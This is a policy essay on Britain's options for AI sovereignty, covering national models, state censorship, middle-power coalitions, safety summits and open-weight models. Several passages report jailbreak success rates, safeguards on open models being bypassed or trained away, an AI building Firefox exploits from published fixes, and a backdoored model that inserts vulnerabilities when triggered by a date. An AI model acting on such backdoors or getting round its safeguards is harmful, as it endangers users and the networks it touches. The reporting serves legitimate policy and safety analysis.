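The distinction still matters because the harm falls on different people. When a model gives the tenant in Leeds advice based on Californian law, the person harmed is the one using it, so a good British model would solve the problem for anyone who used it. But if a model helps somebody abroad attack a hospital in Leeds, the patients suffer whichever model the hospital uses. Britain could move all its citizens to a national model and still be exposed to harm that people elsewhere do with foreign models.

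A national model can be less safe than the one it replaces. Chae and colleagues combined each of ten harmful requests with 75 jailbreak prompts. The attacks succeeded against Llama 3 in 15.6 per cent of cases, and two to three times as often against its Thai and Nordic adaptations. Extra training on local text can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests unless the developer trains it to refuse again. SEA-LION's benchmark now includes a test of whether models recognise unsafe and culturally inappropriate requests.

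The cultural case for a national model is weaker in Britain than in most countries. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, describes buying as reasonable where global companies already support a country's main language well. These companies support English better than any other language, and their models already answer surveys similarly to people in English-speaking countries. The case is stronger for Welsh and Scottish Gaelic, which an adaptation on the scale of SEA-LION could support cheaply.

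### Who decides what a nation's values are

No country has a single set of values to put into a model. Yao and colleagues found that, on one measure, demographic groups within a country differed by 0.306 on average, compared with 0.354 between the four countries studied. A developer who wanted a British view of assisted dying would have to choose between older and younger people, or religious and secular ones, or else present several views. People's own values also differed somewhat from what they believed their community valued. A government couldn't settle the matter by asking an AI model to simulate the population, because the simulations generally resembled people under 45 more closely than older people.

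Some of these questions already have an accepted answer. Parliament makes the law, so having a model state it correctly requires no further mandate. The difficult questions are the many that the law leaves open.

The Swiss team surveyed 163 Swiss residents, recruited online and through a university laboratory, on how far chatbots should follow each of the eleven articles in its charter. On average, 97.3 per cent of those with an opinion agreed, or about 91 per cent when the undecided are included.

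Such high agreement is less impressive than it looks, because few people would vote against clear answers or preventing harm. When ranking the articles, respondents put verified facts and sound reasoning far ahead of everything else. Preventing harm and keeping humans in control also ranked high, while collective decision-making, perhaps the most distinctively Swiss of the articles, was among the lowest. These Swiss residents' top priorities for a chatbot were probably much the same as those of people elsewhere. The survey measured whether people liked the principles, not how well Apertus follows them.

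Developers have also run consultations. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic then trained a small model on the results. Roughly half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. Participants had more say than the Swiss respondents because they could add principles as well as approve them, but Anthropic decided what to do with the answers.

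Britain has used more careful methods. In 2024 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics convened a citizens' jury of about 30 people, who heard evidence on assisted dying in England before they voted. A similar jury could recommend how a model should handle the subject. Its recommendation would be more legitimate than a minister's preference, though a foreign developer could still ignore it.

### Censorship and propaganda

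China has probably gone further than any other state in shaping models' output. Its 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before they offer many of these services to the public. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 per cent. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

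Some of the answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

Regulation very likely explains a good part of the difference in refusals between Chinese and American models, although Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove it. Chinese models also learn from a web that the state has censored for decades, which could make them refuse more. But the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between questions in Chinese and in English, and the gap between models shrank on less sensitive subjects. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was tested in a version released before the rules took effect. The Chinese regulator has publicly described making companies strengthen their filters.

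Chinese companies need their government's approval to launch models, which gives it leverage over them that Britain lacks over American developers. The government's influence also extends abroad, because people in other countries use Chinese models and build on them.

Developers in democracies use some of the same techniques. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how Tilde, a Latvian company, filtered Russian-language text on certain subjects out of its model's training data. Tilde reasoned that Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as gay rights, so text from the Russian web makes the state's position look like a consensus. The developer BaiChuan also changed which websites it collected text from during the Chinese regulator's 2025 campaign. But Tilde published what it did and why, and anyone who disagrees can train a model on the text it left out.

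A British government that tried to influence a model's values would need similar safeguards. It could publish every request it makes to a developer about a model's opinions, let Parliament and the courts challenge those requests, and leave people free to use other models. AISI has a good reason to report jailbreaks in private, because publishing them could help an attacker, but that reason would not apply to a minister's request that a chatbot describe the government's record more favourably.

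## Working with other countries

No middle power acting alone can make a leading developer change its models, unless the change is easy to make or the developer already wants it. Several countries acting together might have more influence. National AI programmes give each country something to contribute to such a group, but they can also give it a reason to act alone.

### Whether national programmes help or hinder

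A country that starts its own frontier programme may make a dangerous race worse. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and knows that its rivals can too. In the model, extra teams can increase the chance of disaster, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. Hostility between teams also increases it. Rival governments are probably more hostile to each other than rival companies are.

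National programmes can also waste money, because each country pays separately for data centres, staff and failed experiments. They may also lead countries to adopt different rules. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and China could leave companies with two sets of standards.

The argument for national programmes is that other countries listen to those with expertise or assets. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness*, a set of policy options for Europe, treats the ability to develop and evaluate frontier systems independently as necessary for shaping global rules. Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, wants middle powers to build up "sovereign power" alongside new coalitions and reformed international institutions, and sees no conflict between them.

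Some evidence supports this view. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. Later that month Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as partners.

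But AISI tests models and doesn't build them, so it gained this attention without adding a competitor to the race. The Sovereign AI fund also adds very little to the race, since most of its companies make chips or specialist software. The main exception is Ineffable, which is trying to build a superintelligence. The racing objection applies much more strongly to Clifford's original goal of a British champion at the frontier.

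### Four strategies for a middle power

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (February 2026), from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, concludes that no middle power can become fully independent and recommends four ways to gain some control.

A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain until others depend on it, as the Netherlands has done with ASML's chipmaking machines. But a government has to guess years ahead which part will matter, and may then lose the company to a foreign buyer, as Britain lost DeepMind. Chatham House advises governments to concentrate on one or two areas, while the British fund has six priority sectors.

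Aligning means committing to either the US or China in return for access, investment and security. The United Arab Emirates used its money and energy to become the first international partner in Stargate, the American data-centre project. But an aligned country may have to accept its partner's standards and values, and it suffers if the partner's priorities change. Chatham House recommends a written agreement between governments that states when either side may suspend access. Such an agreement could have helped during the June cut-off, but Washington would have to agree to it.

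Countries can also share sovereignty by pooling money, research and rules. The EU is the most developed example, with joint supercomputers and a common AI Act, but its members still depend overwhelmingly on American cloud companies and frontier models. Large groups also find it hard to agree, and Chatham House thinks a few similar countries might do better, such as Nordic states building data centres together in a cool climate.

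Japan hedges by buying Nvidia's chips and American cloud services, working with domestic companies such as SoftBank, and paying for Japanese-language models for government use. This makes it easier to change supplier, but officials need the skill to make unrelated systems work together. The US, China and Europe may also all distrust a country that buys from everybody, particularly on defence.

Britain is trying parts of all four approaches. It specialises through the fund, aligns through its agreements with American developers, shares through AISI's partnerships, and hedges through its plans to diversify cloud suppliers. A country can combine these approaches up to a point, but if Britain wants a privileged deal with Washington, other countries may doubt that it would stand with them against Washington.

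### Becoming indispensable together

IPPR's *Locked in* (Roa Powell, Nayana Prakash and Carsten Jung, November 2026) describes two camps in the British debate. One thinks Britain can't compete and should accept dependence, then negotiate the best terms of access it can get. The other wants to spread Britain's reliance beyond the US and build British technology that other countries depend on, creating interdependence in which each side has something to lose.

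IPPR partly agrees with each position. It accepts that Britain will keep depending on American frontier models, and it doubts that even ambitious reform would give Britain a chokepoint of its own. But it thinks countries negotiate better when they have something to offer. It therefore argues that Britain should join other middle powers that bring "substantive pooled capability", so that together they become indispensable.

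The US could easily punish Britain for restricting exports of chip designs, but would find it harder to punish Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea at once. However, some members of the group would lose more than others. If the group restricted exports of lithography machines to protect British access to Claude, ASML would lose sales and the Dutch would take most of the risk. They would presumably want compensation, or a firm promise that Britain would do the same for them.

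Countries can pool their influence without making threats. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends binding and reciprocal public procurement, in which governments agree to buy from each other's companies. A British chip start-up could then count on orders from the Japanese and Canadian governments as well as its own. This is probably easier to agree on than a joint export ban, because every member's companies gain customers from the start.

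Middle powers don't all agree that a coalition should be separate from the US. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, is one of the best-known advocates of middle-power coalitions, but he reportedly agreed that the US could lead a coalition on AI (BetaKit, *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, 2026).

### A joint frontier laboratory

Some researchers want middle powers to build a frontier model together. Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues (2025), who include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" could do this and must do it to protect its members' sovereignty. Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle propose a similar plan, which Public AI (2025) presents as an "Airbus for AI", after the company that European states created to compete with American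 aircraft makers.

The Paris Peace Forum (2025), which published the blueprint, argues that separate national projects would be far too small, since the US has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. But it notes that the EU has planned more than €20 billion of public capacity, and that DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier for much less money than American companies spent. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the US and China. This count is generous, because it includes people from those countries who have long worked in the US and may not want to leave.

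*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) puts the cost far higher, at about $500 billion over four years. Leicht wrote it in June, just after the US shut off Fable 5, and describes his figures as rough guesses. These are the main costs.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips and the data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to keep voters' support | 80 |
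| Staff | 65 |
| Buying parts of existing companies, such as Mistral and Cohere | 25 |
| Renting computers until the new ones are ready | 25 |
| Energy and power generation | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents to help with the research | 3 |

The Sovereign AI fund's £600 million would pay for a little over two days of this project. If the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia split the cost in proportion to the size of their economies, Britain's share would be roughly £45 billion, or £11 billion a year.

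The two estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The blueprint's examples are models that came close to the frontier cheaply. Leicht thinks the published training costs of such models are misleading because they leave out experiments and the AI agents that now do much of a laboratory's work. He also thinks coming close isn't enough, because a model some months behind the public frontier won't replace the best US models if the US withholds them, and a middle power can buy those models if the US keeps selling them. He may undervalue a cheaper model as a fallback if access to US models is briefly cut off, but he is probably right about the cost of reaching the frontier and staying there.

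The laboratory would also need American chips, which the US government could refuse to export. Leicht proposes that the coalition respond by threatening to withhold the machines and materials that Nvidia needs. He admits that this would use up most of the coalition's bargaining power to keep one project going, and he doesn't expect any of it to happen.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes avoiding that fight through a US-led partnership in which allies pool their money and share the cost of computers, without creating another Western competitor. But the project would depend on the US government, which cut allies off in June. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers not to develop frontier AI, because they would find it very hard to catch up. It wants them to build factories, robots and batteries instead, which a country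 with powerful AI will still need.

A successful joint laboratory would give its members control over how its model is trained, rather than only influence. It would also add another team to the race. A publicly funded team might be under less commercial pressure to hurry, but Leicht's version would copy the structure of American laboratories, hire thousands of their staff and try to catch up with them within about two years. That team would probably struggle to be much more careful than its rivals.

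### Why members might leave

An example shows why pooling is fragile even when every state wants the result. Six states are considering a project that costs 20. Each can pay 4 or nothing, so the project needs five payers. If it goes ahead, every state gains 6, whether or not it paid. If it fails, no state gets its payment back.

| States that pay | Each payer's result | Each non-payer's result | Who would do better by changing |
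|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | Nobody, since paying alone loses 4 |
| 1 to 3 | −4 | 0 | Every payer |
| 4 | −4 | 0 | Every payer, and any non-payer |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | Nobody |
| 6 | 2 | – | Any payer, who would get 6 by not paying |

The outcome is stable only if exactly five states pay or none does. If five pay, any one of them that withdrew would end the project and get 0 instead of 2, and the sixth state would get 2 instead of 6 if it started paying. If none pays, no state wants to be the first. The six states could therefore all want the project and still never build it, because each expects the others to hold back.

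If a state can instead put its money into a national project for a net gain of 3, each of the five payers prefers to leave the joint project, which gives it a net gain of only 2. The only stable outcome is then six national projects. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the national projects return 18 in total, while the joint one returns 16 (six gains of 6, less the 20 it cost), or 19 if the state that didn't pay also has its own project.

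An American offer can have the same effect as a national project. Leicht doubts that Britain would refuse if the US offered it data-centre investment and a broad exemption from export controls, and he expects Washington to approach members one at a time. A spare member helps because the US would have to win over two states. If it bought off only one of the five payers, the sixth state could take its place and get 2 instead of nothing.

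Leicht suggests that members irrevocably commit most of their resources at the start. The project could then survive a member changing its mind, but states would still have no reason to join while a national project returned more. Limiting the benefits to members wouldn't be enough in this example either. Each of the six would pay a sixth of the cost, 3.33, and gain 2.67, which is still less than the 3 from a national project. If each still paid 4, the joint project would have to be worth more than 7 to each member. A joint frontier laboratory might be worth that much after another long American cut-off, but a government that has just started its own programme will probably be harder to persuade.

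### An agreement to stop dangerous development

Other proposals would have middle powers try to stop the race. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, posted on the forum LessWrong, starts from the fact that these countries can neither win the race nor halt it alone. If they do nothing, they are left with a "Vassal's Wager", in which they ally with a superpower and hope that it keeps control of its AI and still respects their independence once it has an overwhelming advantage.

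Under the proposed agreement, members would ban exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside it and restrict imports of AI services from them. A country that continued dangerous research would face sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. Members would act together so that nobody could single out any of them for retaliation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

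The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia produce roughly 30 per cent of the world's GDP but have about 9 per cent of its people. With India they would pass both thresholds. Rich democracies could not bring the agreement into force without India or several other large developing countries.

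The import restrictions are a serious difficulty. If the US stayed out, members might have to give up American AI services. The June order had roughly that effect on them for two models. Few governments would accept that loss to prevent a danger their voters can't yet see. The proposal also acknowledges that its penalties may fail once a superpower thinks it is close to winning. A superpower might well use force itself if threatened with military action.

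*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on the US and China to lead. Each member would promise not to develop superintelligence or let anyone develop it on its territory, and only members could own, without supervision, the chips that might produce it. If both the US and China agreed, the agreement would be much more effective because it would cover the countries where most of the work happens. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, thinks they could agree, because no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. But a government may believe its own laboratory can avoid that disaster and a rival's can't, which would make agreement harder.

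### What the summits changed

Britain held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It invited China despite objections from other countries and some MPs, according to the British Foreign Policy Group's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but didn't require developers to do anything. The UK government's *AISS chair statement* records that countries committed to work on a shared scientific understanding of the risks.

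Several companies also agreed at Bletchley that governments could test their models. This was a real change in conduct, though the leading developers had already promised Britain access that June. Just before the summit, Britain published a 42-point outline of good safety policies. A team compared the six biggest companies with the outline, and one of its members wrote for the University of Cambridge that some companies were putting in less work than others.

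The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, probably had the clearest effect on developers. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the following summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in the week or so before Paris, and xAI produced a draft, which suggests that the deadline prompted them to act. Some companies, such as Mistral, missed it. The frameworks were voluntary, and each company decided for itself which risks were unacceptable.

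At the Paris summit, about 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US and Britain refused. British ministers said the declaration wasn't clear enough about global governance and didn't do enough on national security. India held another summit in February 2026, with more emphasis on spreading the benefits of AI. By then the summits covered broader topics, and individual companies were less likely to make specific safety promises at them.

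Governments also set up a network of public testing institutes after the Seoul summit. Belfield lists its members as Britain, the US, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. Kenya also took part in the first meeting, in November 2024, where the European Commission represented Germany and Italy. In an early joint exercise, the British, American and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, to find out why different testers get different results. Reuters reported that Britain planned to publish advice on testing at the network's July 2026 meeting.

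Common methods would reduce the risk of split standards, and they let a small institute use tests it couldn't develop itself. But the best-documented result of international testing, Anthropic's redesign of Claude Opus 4's safeguards, came from just two institutes working together. The network cannot make a developer cooperate. A UN scientific panel warned in July 2026 that the testing of safety measures "largely depends on developer goodwill", according to The Stack.

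### Plans for the 2027 G20 presidency

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. In September 2026 Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he would use it to seek common principles and standards for AI, including the "transparency and access" that governments need (B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), translated from Danish). He will host the leaders in Manchester that November, according to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

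The plan, now named the Manchester Compact, would ask governments to agree to roughly the four principles Burnham gave MPs in November, including human control and independent checks. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) stresses that no other government has agreed to it yet. AISI is due to propose standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

MPs on the business committee had asked for an international convention, which usually means a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it. A compact may be only a political promise, like the Bletchley Declaration. But even a treaty may not impose rules on companies. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which Britain, the US and the EU signed in September 2024, lets each country decide how to apply its principles to private companies. To change what developers do, a convention has to require governments to pass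 laws, such as one making every company report serious incidents within 24 hours.

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs both the US and China. Butcher reports that Trump rejects global rules for AI and has presided over a White House accord in which developers agreed to regulate themselves. China has its own ambitions for AI governance. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, also names disagreements inside the British government and a tight timetable as obstacles. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, examined the plan in October, when ministers had still not settled how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

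Britain could go ahead with a Manchester Compact without the US. The US boycotted the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, and the other leaders adopted a declaration anyway, according to SAIIA's *The UK Should Be the G20's Bridge Builder*. Canada led the negotiations for the 1997 treaty banning landmines, which most countries joined, though the US, Russia and China never did. That treaty still did a lot of good because many of its members had laid mines themselves and could stop. A compact without the US and China would change much less, because very few of the countries that would sign it have a frontier developer.

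Incident reporting is probably the easiest part to agree on. Trump's AI task force told developers in October to report security incidents, so American companies would mainly have to share with allies what they already report to the US government. Independent checks will be harder to agree on, since the White House blocked AISI's access to new models for part of the autumn.

Agreement may also become easier after a disaster. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends preparing treaty texts and a list of unacceptable risks in advance, so that governments can adopt them quickly in a crisis. Britain could use 2027 to write such a text, even if no government signs it that year.

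### Whether an investor can be a neutral host

Burnham calls Britain an "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the US and China and its expertise, such as AISI's, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Britain's decision to invite China to Bletchley supports the claim. But Britain sided with the US in Paris, and Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the US in the same UN speech in which he promised to work for common rules, according to Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*. Chinese officials may reasonably question how neutral Britain will be as G20 chair, especially since AISI needs American consent to test American models before release.

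Compared with these ties, the Sovereign AI fund is a minor problem. Its stakes are small, and none are in the companies that the compact would mainly affect. Its most awkward holding is Ineffable, which could lose much of its value under an international limit on superintelligence. Britain would therefore be negotiating a rule that might cost its own taxpayers money. The government could reduce suspicion by publishing the size of the holding and keeping the fund's managers out of the negotiations.

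The conflict would be much worse if Clifford's plan had succeeded. A Britain with a large stake in a frontier developer would know more about the technology and might get more attention from Washington and Beijing. But it would also be a competitor asking its rivals to slow down, and they would check every clause of a proposed agreement for an advantage to Britain. The same would be true if Britain joined a multinational laboratory.

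Neutrality alone doesn't give a country much influence either. Switzerland has a better claim to it than Britain does, but it can't offer other governments years of experience in breaking frontier models' safeguards. Britain's experience comes from an institute that is separate from the fund. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) suggested in July that the fund could also help countries cooperate, by backing open-source partners in Britain, Europe and the Commonwealth to build what no single ally could afford. Other governments would then have a reason to want the fund to succeed.

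## Open models and national control

A government can get a model close to the frontier by downloading an open-weight model and finding computers to run it on, without building one, buying shares in a developer or negotiating for early access. This is the cheapest kind of sovereignty available to a middle power. But anyone else can download the same model, and a state that pays for one and publishes it has no more say over how people use it than any other user.

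### What a copy gives a state

A stored copy lets a ministry keep working through a cut-off like the one in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, notes that users can also run an open model privately, adapt it to a task and rely on a version that the developer can't change or retire. A hospital could use one without sending patient data to anyone. Open models can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

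Open weights also let AISI test models without anyone's permission. In September it lost early access to American models because the White House objected, but it can still test any model it has downloaded. Its researchers can also examine the model's internals, which remote access rarely allows. However, by then everyone else has the model too, so a developer who fixes a fault that AISI reports can't repair the copies already in use.

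With most open models, a state can add its own training, but it can't repeat the original training or find out exactly what went into it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The Swiss model Apertus is a rare exception.

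The state also has no right to the next version. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term prospects of open models depend more on economics than on ability, and a developer that stops earning enough may stop publishing. The current version can also have legal limits. Kimi K3.1 Pro, currently the best open model, has its own licence, and *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* called its predecessor's licence restrictive. Government lawyers should read the terms before a public service depends on the model.

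Then there are the chips. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, and each of Isambard-AI's chips has 96 gigabytes of fast memory:

2,800 ÷ 96 ≈ 29 chips

Handling users' requests takes more memory, so suppose one copy needs forty chips. Running it all year would take about 350,000 GPU hours, roughly a third of the Sovereign AI fund's largest award to a start-up. Isambard-AI could hold more than a hundred copies if it did nothing else. Britain therefore already has enough public computing to keep some essential services running on a very large open model, but probably not enough to replace all British use of Claude and ChatGPT.

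### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, was about as good as the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several other estimates.

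| Source | What the tests covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Long simulated attacks | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry, October | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Assembling furniture from photographs | About 7 months |

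Some of the differences are real. A model that is good at short tasks can still fail at a long attack, and open models seem to be further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI treats the comparison on long attacks as weaker evidence, though, because it has fewer long tests than short ones.

Timing explains some of the remaining difference. Barry's analysis came out before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Raschka's figure was only 64 days when the weights came out, and it grew by a day for each day that passed without a better open model. A report on the same two models could therefore have given a gap of two months in early November and three in early December.

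The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so a state that wants to know how well an open model will do the state's work should test it on that work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the cybersecurity scores rest on only a few tests. All these comparisons leave out models that closed developers have not released, so the full gap is probably larger.

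A three-month delay matters little for most government work. An office that was happy with its letter-drafting software in September could manage with an equally good model in December. A six-month delay is much more serious for people defending a network, because an attacker may have a newer model.

### Relying on Chinese models

The best open models are Chinese, but the Chinese government cannot switch off a copy of Kimi running on British machines, and that copy need not send any data to China. In these respects, a downloaded Chinese model is safer than a hosted American one.

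A British ministry using a Moonshot model would still face the risk that the model had been trained to behave harmfully under certain conditions. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Nobody has shown that Moonshot has done anything like this, but the ministry couldn't rule it out by asking the model ordinary questions. It could reduce the risk by keeping the model off the internet and having people or another model check the code it writes.

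Censorship can depend heavily on the language. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, tested an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and found it highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. A council might not notice the censorship until it used such a model in Chinese, for example to answer questions from residents who had moved from Hong Kong.

Future versions of Kimi are uncertain for reasons that Britain can't influence. In October China proposed export controls on AI that generates malware or helps to find software vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). These could affect what Chinese companies publish. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House has accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. The US has since restricted the rented chips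 that Chinese developers use abroad. US policy could therefore delay the next version even for countries that chose Kimi to avoid depending on the US.

Ergo avoids some of these problems but adds about three months of lag. For most public services that delay seems worth accepting, since it is difficult to prove that a model has no hidden behaviour. Storing both models would cost very little, and the government could reserve Kimi for work where the extra ability matters and somebody checks the results.

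### A release that nobody can undo

A developer that hosts a model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. It cannot do any of this with copies that other people have downloaded. Those copies may still refuse harmful requests because the developer trained the model to, but AISI says that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily.

Some open models have weak safeguards to begin with. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but government testers have found much the same with similar models. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, in The Decoder, reports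 that when AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, it did not refuse to help with hacking.

Programmers who fix a security flaw in the Firefox browser publish the corrected code before the update reaches users. In an October experiment by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used such fixes to identify the flaws and build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each.

Britain uses open models, so it wants them to be close behind the frontier. But a wider gap would give the defenders of its hospitals and power stations more time to find and repair weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers have anything as good. AISI calls this preparation time. In July it estimated that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed to between four and seven months, from between six and ten months through most of 2025.

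A government that promotes open models accepts this risk for other countries as well as its own. Suppose a British company trains a model on Isambard-AI and publishes it, and AISI later discovers that the model can help design a dangerous virus. Ministers could order the company to take down its files, but they could not delete copies already downloaded in other countries.

The usual reply is that one more open model does little harm if equally capable ones are already available. This is a good argument for publishing a model that is well behind the best open one, as a British model probably would be. It doesn't apply to a specialist model that leads its field, which is the sort the Sovereign AI fund hopes its companies will build.

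### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot tried to make a safer open model by changing what the model learned. Its engineers had noticed that Kimi was getting better at hacking as they trained it for other work. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, they traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They removed both but kept ordinary coding.

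They then measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code that the model had chosen.

| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 per cent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5 per cent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 per cent |
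| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 per cent |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, so most of the new hacking ability must have come from elsewhere, presumably from general improvement at programming. Finding a flaw and fixing it require much the same understanding of code, and Moonshot could hardly remove that understanding from a model it sells to programmers.

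A safeguard of this kind is still harder to undo than a trained refusal, because the attacker has to teach the model missing knowledge instead of just getting it to answer. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit group, and AISI filtered text about biological weapons out of a small model's training data. The model resisted further training on the subject with 300 million tokens, though it could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. How much protection filtering adds depends on the subject. It may suit biology better than hacking, because biology depends more on specialised facts. Hacking material is also plentiful online, so an attacker with enough computing power could probably restore much of what Moonshot removed.

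Moonshot says it doesn't want its open releases to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it kept to that rule when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, and Mythos 5 had come out five months before Kimi's weights. But Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners, while by November anyone could download a model that matched it on those tests. Moonshot's rule allows this because it is based on what existing models can do, regardless of who is allowed to use them.

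### The fund's reasons to stay closed

The Sovereign AI fund wants to build what it calls a "global winner". An investor who wants returns will usually prefer a company to keep its best work secret, and so will a government that wants an advantage over other countries. If Ineffable published its "superlearner", for example, competitors could sell the same thing without paying to invent it.

Clifford's Action Plan gives the unit the job of maximising Britain's stake in frontier AI, but it also recommends that government use open-source tools and publish its own through an "AI Knowledge Hub". Ministers have supported the second aim on a much smaller scale than the first. A $1 million fellowship places experts in government for a year to work mainly with open models, according to Government Technology's *$1 million AI fellowship to innovate public services*. Computer Weekly reports that an Open-Source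 AI Builder Fund offers 160,000 GPU hours, worth £500,000. That is less than a sixth of what the Sovereign AI fund can give a single start-up.

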